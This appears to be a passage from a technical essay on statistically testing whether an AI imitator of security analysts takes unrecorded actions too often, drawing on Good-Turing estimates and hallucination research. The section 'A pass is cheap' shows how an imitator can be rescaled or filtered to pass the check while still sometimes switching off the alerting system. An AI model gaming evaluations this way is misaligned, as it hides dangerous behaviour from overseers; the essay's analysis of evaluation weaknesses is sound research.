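A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, 3.9 million miles would be enough. These distances are sufficient only if the cars have a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that they are safer.

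The blog Driverless Future objected that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the 275 million miles to 291 million. Fatal crashes are the better unit because several deaths in one crash are not independent events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes estimates in the billions of miles, including RAND's, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low counts. But the 275 million figure doesn't use that distribution, and at 11 billion miles the expected number of deaths is about 99, which is not a low count.

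The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately and considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on them. For crashes that cause a serious injury or a death, it reports a rate 95% below that of human drivers on comparable roads. In three of its five areas, it reports no such crash at all:

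| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Limit for one area | Limit for five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.069 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.142 | 0.219 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.347 | 0.534 |

Waymo lists Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta as 100% reductions, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly. The rule of three puts Waymo's rate in Los Angeles at less than a third of the human rate, while in Atlanta it can't rule out a rate above the human one. In Austin, the upper limit is below the human rate if Austin was the only area of interest from the start, but not if it was picked from the five areas because of its clean record.

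More common events allow firmer comparisons. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. But a report on New York put Waymo's rate of crashes involving death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a single incident accounts for a third of Waymo's rate. Without it, the ratio would fall to about 1.

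Mileage is also not the only evidence about a car's safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would build an autonomous vehicle without many precautions, so the realistic question is how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence developers already have. The writer still finds it useful to check a claim under the best possible conditions, because people keep claiming high levels of safety on far too little evidence.

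## Comparing the imitator's unseen mass with the human figure

An imitator can stay below the rule of three's limit for every action a team thinks to name, yet still take unrecorded actions far too often. The team can detect this by estimating the total share of the imitator's responses that are of types missing from the log, then comparing it with the human missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of that mass is 3% for the alert log.

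### The procedure

1. Before counting anything, write down the rule for grouping responses into action types, the formula for the human interval and the confidence level.
2. Calculate the interval for the human missing mass from the log.
3. Give the imitator fresh alerts of the same kind, in the mix that analysts face, and record one response to each.
4. Group the outputs by the same rule and count those whose types are absent from the log. Keep the log frozen during the count.
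5. Calculate an exact binomial interval for the imitator's unseen mass.
6. Report "too high" if the imitator's interval lies entirely above the human one, "too low" if it lies entirely below, and "undecided" if they overlap.

The grouping rule needs to cover outputs that no analyst would produce, such as a garbled command. These should count as new actions, because discarding them would hide the cases where the imitator differs most from people. The person who groups the outputs should not know which responses came from the model. Mixing in some recent human responses makes this possible.

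The alerts have to be new because the imitator may have memorized the ones in the log. It could return the recorded response to every logged alert and still take unrecorded actions on 7% of new alerts.

Suppose that 1,400 of 20,000 imitator samples are new, or 7%. Either interval could miss the true value, so a team that wants 95% confidence in the verdict can use a 97.5% confidence level for each. The imitator's interval is then 6.6% to 7.4%, and the Normal interval for the analysts is 2.5% to 3.5%. The verdict is "too high", and the imitator takes unrecorded actions between 1.9 and 3.0 times as often as the analysts do.

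The distribution-free intervals don't support rejecting this imitator. At 97.5% confidence, the interval from Chebyshev's inequality extends to 7.9% and the one from Kalai and colleagues to 8.5%, so both contain the imitator's whole interval. The rejection therefore depends on the normal approximation, which is reasonable for a log with 300 singletons.

The verdict can also depend on the confidence level. If each interval had 95% confidence, the human interval from Chebyshev's inequality would end at 6.5%, just below the imitator's lower limit of 6.65%, and the verdict from the same data would be "too high". A team that wants a distribution-free verdict could instead plan to draw 200,000 imitator samples and allow a 4.5% chance of error for the human interval and 0.5% for the imitator's. If 7% of the samples were again new, the Chebyshev interval would end at 6.7% and the imitator's would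 begin at 6.8%.

### How large an excess a log can reveal

Imitator samples are usually easy to collect, so the size of the human log limits how small a difference the check can detect. The table shows how far the imitator's unseen mass must exceed the human figure for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting the excess at 95% confidence. Each log has the same shares of types seen once and twice as the alert log, and the team has sampled the imitator so often that its unseen mass is known almost exactly.

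| Human responses in the log | Normal interval | Chebyshev's inequality | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 11.6 points | 16.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.64 points | 3.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 100,000 | 0.20 points | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 points | 0.37 points | 0.53 points |

To clear the Normal interval in 80% of cases, the excess has to be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 to clear the interval plus 0.84 for the 80% rate). The alert log's standard error is 0.228 points, so the excess has to be 0.64 points. With only 20,000 imitator samples and two separate intervals, it has to be a little over 1 point.

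An imitator that is too cautious can be harder to detect. Both distribution-free intervals for the alert log start at 0%, so the result would be "undecided" even for a model that never did anything new. With the same singleton share, the log would need about 14,000 responses before the lower end of Chebyshev's 95% interval rose above zero.

### Why the training log can be reused

The log used to train the imitator can also define the unseen set and provide the human estimate, because neither depends on the model. Training an imitator on the log afterwards changes neither the number of singletons nor what analysts will do next. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states the underlying bounds for any distribution and any random sample from it, without reference to a model. Engineers normally avoid testing a model on its training data because it will look better on them than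 it is, but the log is not used as test data here.

The imitator's binomial interval is valid for the same reason as in held-out counting, even if the model has memorized the log.

The same human interval can also be used for many imitators. If it contains the true human figure, it does so in every comparison, so a team comparing 50 imitators needs to widen only the imitators' intervals. Dividing their 2.5% error allowance by 50 lowers the bottom of the example imitator's interval from 6.6% to 6.4%.

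Training affects the imitator's own unseen mass. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained small language models on the same text. In models with a lookup table for recent combinations of tokens (words or parts of words), the total probability of continuations that had followed the same three tokens in training rose from 43% to 69% between the first and fourth passes. That probability fell slightly, to 40%, for contexts that the researchers excluded from the training loss after the first pass. An imitator's unseen mass could therefore match the analysts' after one pass through the log and be too low after four. The check should detect this drop, which would be a real change in the model.

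### What a failure proves

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of actions. The unseen set is one such set, so

TV(p, g) ≥ |g(U) − p(U)|.

In the example, the two intervals are 3.1 percentage points apart, so with 95% confidence the imitator's distribution differs from the analysts' by at least 3.1 points in total variation.

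Suppose a judge sees one response that is equally likely to come from an analyst or the imitator. The best possible judge is right with probability one half plus half the total variation distance. If the true shares of new types are 7% for the imitator and 3% for the analysts, a judge who answers "imitator" for every new type and "analyst" for everything else is right about 52% of the time. A judge who used more than novelty could do much better, because the gap on U is only a lower limit on the total variation distance.

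A gap of this size could easily go unnoticed in the training loss, because correcting the imitator's unseen mass from 7% to 3% would reduce its average loss by only about 0.015 nats.

A failure doesn't show that the extra actions are harmful, or that people never take them. It could also come from a faulty human interval. Good-Turing assumes independent draws, and words in natural text, for example, are not independent. Yu and colleagues used a version of Good-Turing on 49.7 million tokens of text to predict how often the next token would be one that had never followed the same two tokens. Across contexts of different frequencies, the predictions were only 87% to 88.5% of the values measured in a similar amount of held-out text. A similar shortfall appeared when they split the training text in two, so a difference between the two bodies of text was not the only cause.

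If the alert log had the same error, the true missing mass and a perfect imitator's unseen mass would both be about 3.4%. The interval from 10,000 responses still includes that value. With 100,000 responses and the same singleton share, the interval would extend only to 3.2%, and the check would reject a perfect imitator. Violations of the assumptions are more damaging with a larger log because the interval narrows without any reduction in the bias.

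The recent human responses mixed in with the imitator's can serve as a check. If the share of new types among them is also above the human interval, then the interval or the grouping is wrong, or the analysts have changed.

### Sampling settings and outside training data

Users of language models can adjust how varied the outputs are. The most common setting, temperature (T), replaces each probability g(a) with one proportional to g(a)^(1/T). A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward likely outputs, and one above 1 shifts it toward unlikely ones.

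Suppose an imitator spreads 93% of its probability evenly over 100 recorded types and 7% evenly over 7,000 unseen ones. If the temperature applies to whole actions, the same model can get all three verdicts:

| Temperature | Imitator's unseen mass | Verdict with 20,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3% | Too low |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | Undecided |
| 1.0 | 7.0% | Too high |
| 1.2 | 19% | Too high |

Truncation has a similar effect. Keeping only the most likely 95% of the probability would remove five of the seven percentage points on unseen types. The other two would make up 2.1% of the remaining probability, which is too low. Language models apply these settings to each token, not each action, so a team has to measure the effect by sampling.

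The result therefore applies only to the model with the settings tested, so the team should test the settings it will use. If an optimizer will draw on the model's untruncated distribution at temperature 1, a pass at 0.9 is irrelevant.

Tuning a model's temperature to match the variety of human responses can also make what the model says less human. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compared the responses of three language models, each prompted 100 times, to the first words that 100 people associated with a cue. People gave an average of 38.4 different responses per cue, while the models gave 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the models' averages rose to 33.8, 27.5 and 2.6, but their responses became less typical of what people say. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", while one model gave that answer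 every time.

Temperature matters less for some models. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a study of generated English and Czech texts, found that at temperatures of both 0 and 1, several models used vocabulary about as varied as that of human texts.

An imitator may also have learned from far more than the log. A language model's training data might describe the practices of thousands of security teams, so some of its new responses could be routine elsewhere. The comparison is still valid for the team that produced the log, and "too high" still means that the model takes unrecorded actions more often than these analysts do. But a high estimate is weaker evidence that the model is inventing actions. If the model is supposed to represent analysts in general, the log should come from many teams, and the human estimate should leave out one team at a time.

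### A pass is cheap

Anyone can make a model pass without teaching it anything about which unrecorded actions people take. Let t be the Good-Turing estimate, N1/n. The new probabilities are

- g(a) × t / g(U) for each unseen action
- g(a) × (1 − t) / (1 − g(U)) for each recorded action.

Rescaling sets the model's unseen mass to exactly t, the centre of the human interval. For the imitator with 7% unseen mass, every unseen action becomes 3/7 as likely as before, and every recorded action becomes about 4% more likely. The ratios between unseen actions don't change, so a model that was a thousand times more likely to switch off the alerting system than to phone the hotel is still a thousand times more likely to do so.

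This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. A short program could check whether each output's type is in the log. It would accept every output whose type is there and accept each of the others with a probability of 41%, drawing again after each rejection. The share of new actions would fall from 7% to 3%.

Rescaling improves the model if the human total really is 3%. But once a team has set the model's total to match the estimate, passing the comparison is almost no evidence that the rest of the model is right. A program that copied responses from the log 97% of the time and switched off the alerting system the other 3% would also pass.

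Some older language models set the total unseen mass by design. Slava Katz's 1987 back-off method uses Good-Turing discounts to lower the probabilities of words that have followed a given context. It gives the freed probability to words that have never followed that context, in proportion to how often they follow a shorter one. Singleton counts therefore set the total, and the shorter context determines how it is divided. The method can give a large part of the unseen mass to a word that is common in general but ungrammatical in this context.

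A model can also get the total unseen mass right by accident. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) reports that models trained on artificial languages, where the true probability of every sequence was known, gave too little probability to rare well-formed sequences and too much to rare ill-formed ones. These two errors partly cancel in a total over unseen sequences.

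### Novelty in human and generated text

Researchers have made similar comparisons for text by counting how many n-grams (runs of n words) in a model's output are absent from its training data, then doing the same for human-written text. The human figure is counted directly from held-out text, so it doesn't need a Good-Turing estimate.

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), an early comparison, found that 6% of word pairs in human text were new, compared with 2% to 3% in text from models trained on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. For runs of three words, the figures were 31% for people and 17% to 22% for the models. Beyond six words, the models produced more new runs than people did. The models' unseen mass would therefore be too low if a type were a word pair and too high if it were a run of seven words, because finer types can raise a model's unseen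 mass faster than people's.

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) reports the opposite pattern for models trained on much more text. Their output was less novel than human text for runs of more than four tokens and slightly more novel for shorter ones. Larger models produced less novel text than smaller ones. The difference in scale may explain the reversal.

The 2024 study also found that a quarter of the texts set aside for validation shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data. Using these texts as the human baseline makes people look less original than they are, and can make an ordinary model look too novel. The researchers instead used documents written after the training data's cutoff date.

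*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that human texts have more distinct n-grams relative to their length than generated texts, for every n from one to four. The general pattern remains when words that occur only once are excluded. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 judgments from expert writers. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty did not strike the experts as creative. In text from open-source models, but not in human text, more novel expressions tended to fit their context less well.

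### Passwords

Password research comes closer to comparing a model with an unknown human distribution. Leaked databases provide samples of the passwords people choose, and attackers build models to guess the rest.

Blocki and Liu (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, ask how many passwords an ideal attacker who knew the human distribution could guess. In one method, they split a sample in two, list the most common passwords in the first part, and measure what fraction of the second part is on the list. As the list grows, this fraction levels off at about 1 − N1/n, where n is the sample size and N1 is the number of passwords that appear only once. This is the Good-Turing estimate of the probability of everything already seen. For the RockYou leak, this bound is 62.64%, so about 37% of the passwords in the sample appeared only once. A second method,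 based on linear programming, raises the bound to 72.70%.

These bounds hold whatever the shape of the distribution, and they reveal large errors in existing models. With about 8.4 million guesses per account, none of the models Blocki and Liu tested would crack more than 14% of the passwords from the web host 000webhost. The bounds show, with 99% confidence, that an ideal attacker would crack at least 39.16%.

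For models that guess in order of probability, this also sets a lower bound on the total variation distance between the model and human distributions. People give at least 39.16% of their probability to the 8.4 million most popular passwords, but at most 14% to the model's top 8.4 million. The model gives its own top list at least as much probability as it gives the people's list. The gaps between the human and model probabilities for the two lists must therefore add up to at least 25.16 points, so at least one gap, and hence the total variation distance, is at least 12.58 points.

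*Confident Monte Carlo* (Liu, Blocki and Bai) addresses password models too large to enumerate. The usual method estimates how many guesses a model would need by weighting each sampled password by the inverse of its probability. The paper gives a case in which this method predicts that an attacker will crack every password when the true number is zero. Counting new outputs avoids this problem because each sample adds either zero or one to the total, so no rare output can dominate the result.

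### Simulated people

Language models that simulate people in surveys, product tests and conversations are also imitators. Several recent studies compare their rare behaviour with that of real people, and many find that the models' behaviour varies too little. In a number-choosing game discussed in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human choices, 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people did. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports a similar loss of variability in simulated shopping surveys.

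Other simulators also add behaviour that people don't show. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), simulated participants in product tests complained about imaginary loading times and praised icons that didn't exist, while real opinions were understated or missing. Such a simulator could match the human unseen mass because its invented behaviour offsets the real behaviour it leaves out.

Some comparisons can't measure unseen mass because their lists of actions are closed. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 2.12 million interactions by 200 users of the video platform Kuaishou, sorted into 22 kinds of action. Real users responded positively, for example by liking or buying something, in under 10% of cases, and the simulators overestimated engagement by 40% to 60%. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng,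 Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated office workers by total variation and other measures, but with only six labels, such as "use computer" and "have meal". When every label on a closed list occurs in the human data, the unseen mass is zero for both people and simulators.

The closest study to the full check is *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* by Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026). They took real conversations with an AI assistant, 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 language models play the user with the same goals. Another model described how each user behaved, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. Mehri and colleagues also compared real users with other real users, which shows how large a difference to expect from a perfect simulator.

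On coding, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.028 between the two groups of real users and 0.246 for the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model missed terse and commanding users, and added greetings and enthusiastic thanks that real users rarely offered. For every simulator, a simple classifier distinguished real from simulated descriptions with at least 90.92% accuracy. By the formula for the best possible judge, this implies a total variation distance of at least about 82 points between the descriptions.

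This still doesn't test unseen mass. The clusters come from the real and simulated conversations together, so the human record alone doesn't determine what counts as unseen. Mehri and colleagues also add a small constant to every cluster when calculating some measures, which hides the difference between a rare behaviour and an absent one.

Noorani and colleagues use Good-Turing with language models, but to estimate how much of a model's own distribution its sampled answers have missed. Rajaraman and colleagues use the missing mass to bound an imitator's errors in theory. No published study appears to have compared a Good-Turing interval from a log of human actions with a count of an imitator's actions absent from that log. The conversations that Mehri and colleagues used would be a good place to start. A researcher could define the behaviour types from the real conversations alone, calculate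 the share that occur once, and count how many simulated conversations match none of them.

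## What a correct total does not show: which unseen actions get the weight

Suppose that two imitators assign the same probabilities to the 620 action types recorded in the alert log, and that both put 3% of their probability on actions absent from it, which matches the true human figure. Imitator A gives each unseen action the same probability as the analysts do. Imitator B gives the unseen actions that analysts take only a third as much, and spreads the other two percentage points over 2,000 actions that no analyst ever takes, at 0.001% each.

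| Share of probability | Analysts | Imitator A | Imitator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Unseen actions that analysts sometimes take | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Never-taken actions | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Both imitators pass the check on total unseen mass. Testing one named action at a time can't tell them apart either, because the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the human rate of an unrecorded action. That is thirty times the probability that imitator B gives to each of its 2,000 unrecorded actions.

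No calculation on the log alone can distinguish the two imitators, because each recorded response has the same probability under both, which makes the whole log equally likely. A team could reject imitator B if it had listed all 2,000 actions as a single class before reading the log, because B gives that class 2% and the limit is 0.03%. But the team would already have to know which actions people never take to write that list. Listing the new actions that each imitator produces doesn't help, because every action on either list has a count of zero.

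Yet imitator B takes a never-taken action about once in 50 alerts, and imitator A never does.

### Counts treat all unseen actions alike

Swapping the labels of two unseen actions, such as phoning the hotel and switching off the alerting system, does not change the table of counts. A method that uses only the counts must therefore give both actions the same probability.

Orlitsky and Suresh (2015), in *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, call a method natural if it gives equal probability to types that occur equally often in the sample. They prove that the best natural method divides the missing mass equally among the unseen types, even if its designer knows the human distribution exactly.

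An equal division can be very far from what people do. Suppose that a million possible responses are missing from the log, and that analysts take 1,000 of them, each 0.003% of the time. The best natural method gives each of the million 0.000003%. Its total of 3% is correct, but 99.9% of that total goes to actions the analysts never take. Its divergence from the human distribution is at least 0.03 × ln 1,000, or about 0.21 nats. Imitator B's divergence is 0.03 × ln 3, or 0.033 nats, so it models the analysts much better than any method that uses only counts could.

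Good-Turing methods come close to the best possible from counts. Orlitsky and Suresh study a simple version that uses Good-Turing estimates for rare types and recorded frequencies for common ones. With n responses, its divergence from the true distribution exceeds that of the best natural method by at most about 3/n^(1/3) on average, or 0.14 nats for 10,000 responses, however many types are possible. For a more complicated version, the excess shrinks roughly as 1/√n. In simulations with 10,000 possible types, a simple version performed about as well as the best natural method on all six distributions they tried.

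Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *Besting Good–Turing*. They first estimate how the probabilities of all the types are spread, choosing the spread that makes the observed counts most likely, and then use it to convert each count into a probability. Their benchmark is the best method that knows the full list of probabilities but not which type has which. Apart from logarithmic factors, their method's excess error over this benchmark shrinks as n^(−2/3), while the worst-case excess error of the usual mixture of Good-Turing and recorded frequencies can't shrink faster than about 1/√n. The new method also did better on English text and US census data. But it too gives all types with the same count the same probability, so it can't distinguish the hotel call from switching off the alerts.

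### When nothing distinguishes one unseen action from another

A model can do better than counts only if something about the unseen actions indicates which ones people take. Two theoretical papers on language models analyze the case where nothing does. They are about true and false statements, but their mathematics also applies to actions. A true statement corresponds to an action that people sometimes take, and a false statement to one they never take.

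In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala make these assumptions, restated here for actions:

- Each response contains one action and is an independent draw from the human distribution.
- The log contains only actions that people really take.
- Never-taken actions are far more numerous than the others. For each never-taken action, there are at most e^(−s) actions that people take, where s is a large number.
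- Given the log, every unseen action is equally likely to be one that people take, and has the same expected probability.

The bound also depends on calibration. Sort all actions into groups to which the model gives similar probabilities. The model is calibrated if, in every group, its probabilities match the average human probability. The miscalibration, Mis, is the total variation distance between the model and these group averages. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

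g(H) ≥ N1/n − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n).

A calibrated model trained on plenty of data therefore gives never-taken actions a total probability of at least about the singleton share. Dividing 3% equally among a million unseen actions, for example, is perfectly calibrated, because the average human probability of those actions is also 3% divided by a million. An exact copy of the analysts would also be calibrated, and would never take an action from H, but under the last assumption a model could only become such a copy by luck.

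For the alert log, the bound gives no useful information because, at 95% confidence, the last term alone is 5.4 percentage points, more than the singleton share of 3%. With a million responses and the same singleton share, the last term would fall to 0.54 points. If there were also a million never-taken actions for each action that people take, a calibrated imitator would have to put at least 2.4% of its probability on H.

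Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, remove the condition about calibration. They use the word innovation for any probability that a model gives to outputs absent from its data, which is g(U) in the notation used here. Let |U| be the number of unseen actions, and suppose that people take at most K of them. If each unseen action is equally likely to be one of the K, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

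g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K / (δ|U|)).

With a million unseen actions, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bracketed term is 1 − 1,000/50,000 = 0.98, so at least 98% of the model's unseen mass falls on never-taken actions.

The bound holds because each unseen action has at most a 0.1% chance of being one that people take. The expected share of the model's unseen mass on such actions is therefore at most 0.1%, however the model distributes that mass. Since the share cannot be negative, it can exceed 2% at most one time in twenty, or its average would be above 0.1%. The 95% here is a probability over the human distributions that could have produced this log, unlike the confidence levels of the earlier intervals.

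A second theorem gives a weaker bound with higher confidence. With a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, or 99.9% in this example, at least 1/(K + 1) of the unseen mass is on never-taken actions. The K actions that people take can't contain all of the unseen mass if the model spreads it thinly, and if the model concentrates it on one action, that action is almost certainly a never-taken one.

The length of the log doesn't appear in either bound. Das and Srivastava conclude that, under these assumptions, a model can avoid false outputs completely only by never producing anything new.

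Both imitators from the start of this section do much better than the 98% bound. Imitator A puts none of its unseen mass on never-taken actions, and imitator B puts two thirds of it there. Either result would be extremely unlikely if all unseen actions were equally plausible given the log. The theorems matter in practice only if that assumption is roughly true.

### Experiments with simple models

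In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested how singletons relate to false statements, using facts about films. Each fact lists an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on 10,000 facts at a time and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false facts in the models' output rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false facts can stay below the share of singletons because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound.

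A bigram model generates the year from the genre alone, so it can easily give a real film the wrong year. This makes it a good illustration of the theory but a poor test of whether models can distinguish plausible new facts from implausible ones.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false output by about 40% in Google's T5-small. Late repetition made the two GPT-2 models worse, but early repetition cut their false output by 8% to 10%. The researchers think repetition moves probability from uncertain statements to well-learned ones. If so, the method lowers the total unseen mass without improving how that mass is distributed. An imitator trained this way would take fewer actions that people never take, but also fewer of the rare actions that people do take.

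Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with biographical records and n-gram models, which choose each item based on the previous n − 1 items. Every new record the models produced was false, so the rate of new outputs equaled the rate of false ones.

They then tried a case in which some new outputs could be right. They trained n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews, using the previous one to six words to choose the next. One human judge labelled about 900 of the new texts according to whether each could be a review, and four language models answered a similar question. For every judge, the share of texts that weren't reviews closely followed the share that were new. The result was similar when texts counted as new only if a similarity score showed that they differed in meaning from every training review.

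This relationship probably depends on the kind of model. An n-gram model joins fragments that fit locally, and most of the results make little sense as a whole. A modern language model can write new reviews that any judge would accept, so few of its reviews would fail the test even though nearly all would be absent from the training data. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models.

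### Are unseen actions really indistinguishable?

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala restrict their theorem to facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch on a particular day. They see no statistical reason for models to make mistakes about facts that follow rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. They acknowledge that a model might make fewer false statements about people with regular eating habits, whose lunches are partly predictable.

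The theorems allow for some predictability through a factor r. No unseen action may be more than r times as likely as the average one to be something that people do. Das and Srivastava show that their bound then becomes

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − rK / (δ|U|)).

In the example with a million unseen actions, the bracket falls from 98% at r = 1 to 80% at r = 10 and to zero at r = 50. The average unseen action has at most a 0.1% chance of being one that analysts take, so r = 50 means a 5% chance. Anyone who knows the job would surely put the hotel call's chance higher. For human actions with recognizable purposes, the assumption is so far off that the bound is useless.

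A model that can distinguish unseen actions may still do so poorly. Measuring this directly requires knowing the true distribution. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) created one by training a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treating the model's output as an artificial language. The study then trained other models on a million sentences of this language and compared their probabilities with the true ones for 500,000 new sentences.

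After about five passes through the data, a medium-sized GPT-2 model gave both common and rare training sentences almost exactly the right probabilities. It still gave new sentences too little probability, especially rare ones. The excess probability went to sentences that the researchers had deliberately garbled, not to common ones, the same kind of error as imitator B's. More training data reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it, and it was worse for more predictable languages.

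The artificial language gives every possible sentence at least a tiny probability, so it strictly has no never-taken actions, and the garbled sentences are the nearest equivalent. The study's models were also far less able to generalize than current ones. In July 2026, for example, a mathematician working with the model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials. The correct counterexample and countless incorrect ones all had a count of zero in the training data.

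### A band of plausible candidates

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) divides unseen statements into two groups instead of assuming they all look alike. One is a small group of candidates, each with a chance between α and β of being true, given the training data. The other contains all remaining unseen statements, which the paper still assumes look alike. The paper calls a true statement absent from the training data a discovery, which corresponds to an unseen action that people do take.

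A model can't make discoveries among the candidates without also making mistakes. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model will average one mistake per discovery, however it chooses among them.

How much probability goes to discoveries also depends on ρ, the share of the model's unseen mass that falls outside the band. If the model is well calibrated and the sample is large, the expected probability of a discovery lies between

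α × (1 − ρ) × N1/n and β × N1/n.

Suppose the alert log were large enough for this to apply, and that α = 0.2, β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5. An imitator with a total unseen mass of 3% would then be expected to put between 0.3% and 1.8% on unseen actions that analysts take, and the rest on actions they never take. Only the 3% comes from the log. The other three numbers depend on what the actions are and how the model generalizes, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

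They tested the theory on materials science with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. For each question, the model received a set of elements, some desired properties and the positions of the atoms in a crystal, but not which atom was which. It had to give the material's exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 version of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version.

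The researchers built training sets in which the share of singletons ranged from 0% to 100%. Here a singleton was a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appeared in only one training example. Each model first trained on 10,000 examples, then on another 4,000 that included written reasoning. The table gives the share of test questions for which gpt-oss-20b found the right formula at least once in 16 attempts.

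| Share of singletons in training | With atom positions | Without atom positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

A model that could not tell unseen formulas apart would rarely find the exact one. The details in the question helped, since the success rate with all singletons fell from 27.8% to 13.9% when the model received only the elements.

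In this test, between 98% and 99% of the output was absent from the training data at every singleton share, but more of this unseen output was correct when the training set had more singletons. The total unseen mass alone would therefore barely distinguish these models. On other materials from the 2024 database that the researchers had held back from training, the total rose with the singleton share, and so did both discoveries and mistakes.

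In the second experiment, on genomics, the models received a 200-base stretch of DNA and had to find the single edit that would change its activity by specified amounts in three types of human cell. They first trained on 20,000 examples. A sequence counted as a singleton if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other. Again, the models found more correct edits as the share of singletons rose.

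Variety in the training data is one alternative explanation, since a set with more singletons usually covers more kinds of material. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fixed the number of element sets at 5,000 in training sets of 10,000 examples and varied only the share of singletons, from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still increased with the share of singletons. But this benefit disappeared when gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second set of examples three or five times instead of once. The repetition also made the model less well calibrated on the training sets with many singletons.

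The experiments show that models can use information about unseen options to pick out correct ones, and that training can change how well they do this while the total stays the same. The results don't establish that the singleton share predicts how well an imitator will place its unseen mass. The researchers chose the examples to produce a given share, so that share no longer estimates the missing mass of the database. They also counted only exact matches, although other formulas might have met the same requirements.

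### What generalization adds, and how data can test it

An imitator generalizes by using similarities between actions. If the log contains many calls to employees and their managers, a call to an employee's hotel is a reasonable extrapolation. But if analysts often mute a single faulty alert rule, an imitator could wrongly extrapolate from that to switching off the whole system. The log contains neither the hotel call nor the shutdown, so its counts can't show which extrapolation is right.

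New human responses can show whether imitator A or B is the better model. Suppose the team freezes both and records 5,000 more responses, of which about 150 are of types absent from the original log. Imitator A gives each of these types three times the probability that B does. The new responses are therefore 3^150 times as likely under A, which is overwhelming evidence for A.

A team that has only imitator B can't make this comparison. It can't use B's average loss on the new responses instead, because erratic analysts also raise that loss.

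The team could instead add the new responses to the log and repeat the check on the total without retraining the imitator. By the earlier estimate, 5,000 more responses would reduce the human missing mass to about 2.15%. The probability that imitator B gives to unseen human actions would shrink in proportion, from 1% to about 0.7%, but it would still give 2% to actions that humans never take. Its total would be 2.7%, about half a percentage point too high. The margin of error for a log of 15,000 responses would be about 0.3 points, so the team would probably detect the excess.

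Ruling out smaller errors takes far more data. Actions that humans never take are always part of the unseen set, so an imitator's total unseen mass is an upper limit on its probability of taking one. Without further assumptions, counts cannot give a tighter limit. For imitator A, which never takes such an action, the limit is still 3% with the original log and 2.15% with the longer one. To lower it to 0.1%, the team would need a log long enough to bring the human missing mass down to 0.1%. If the missing mass kept following the rough power law fitted to the alert log earlier, that would take about 7 million responses.

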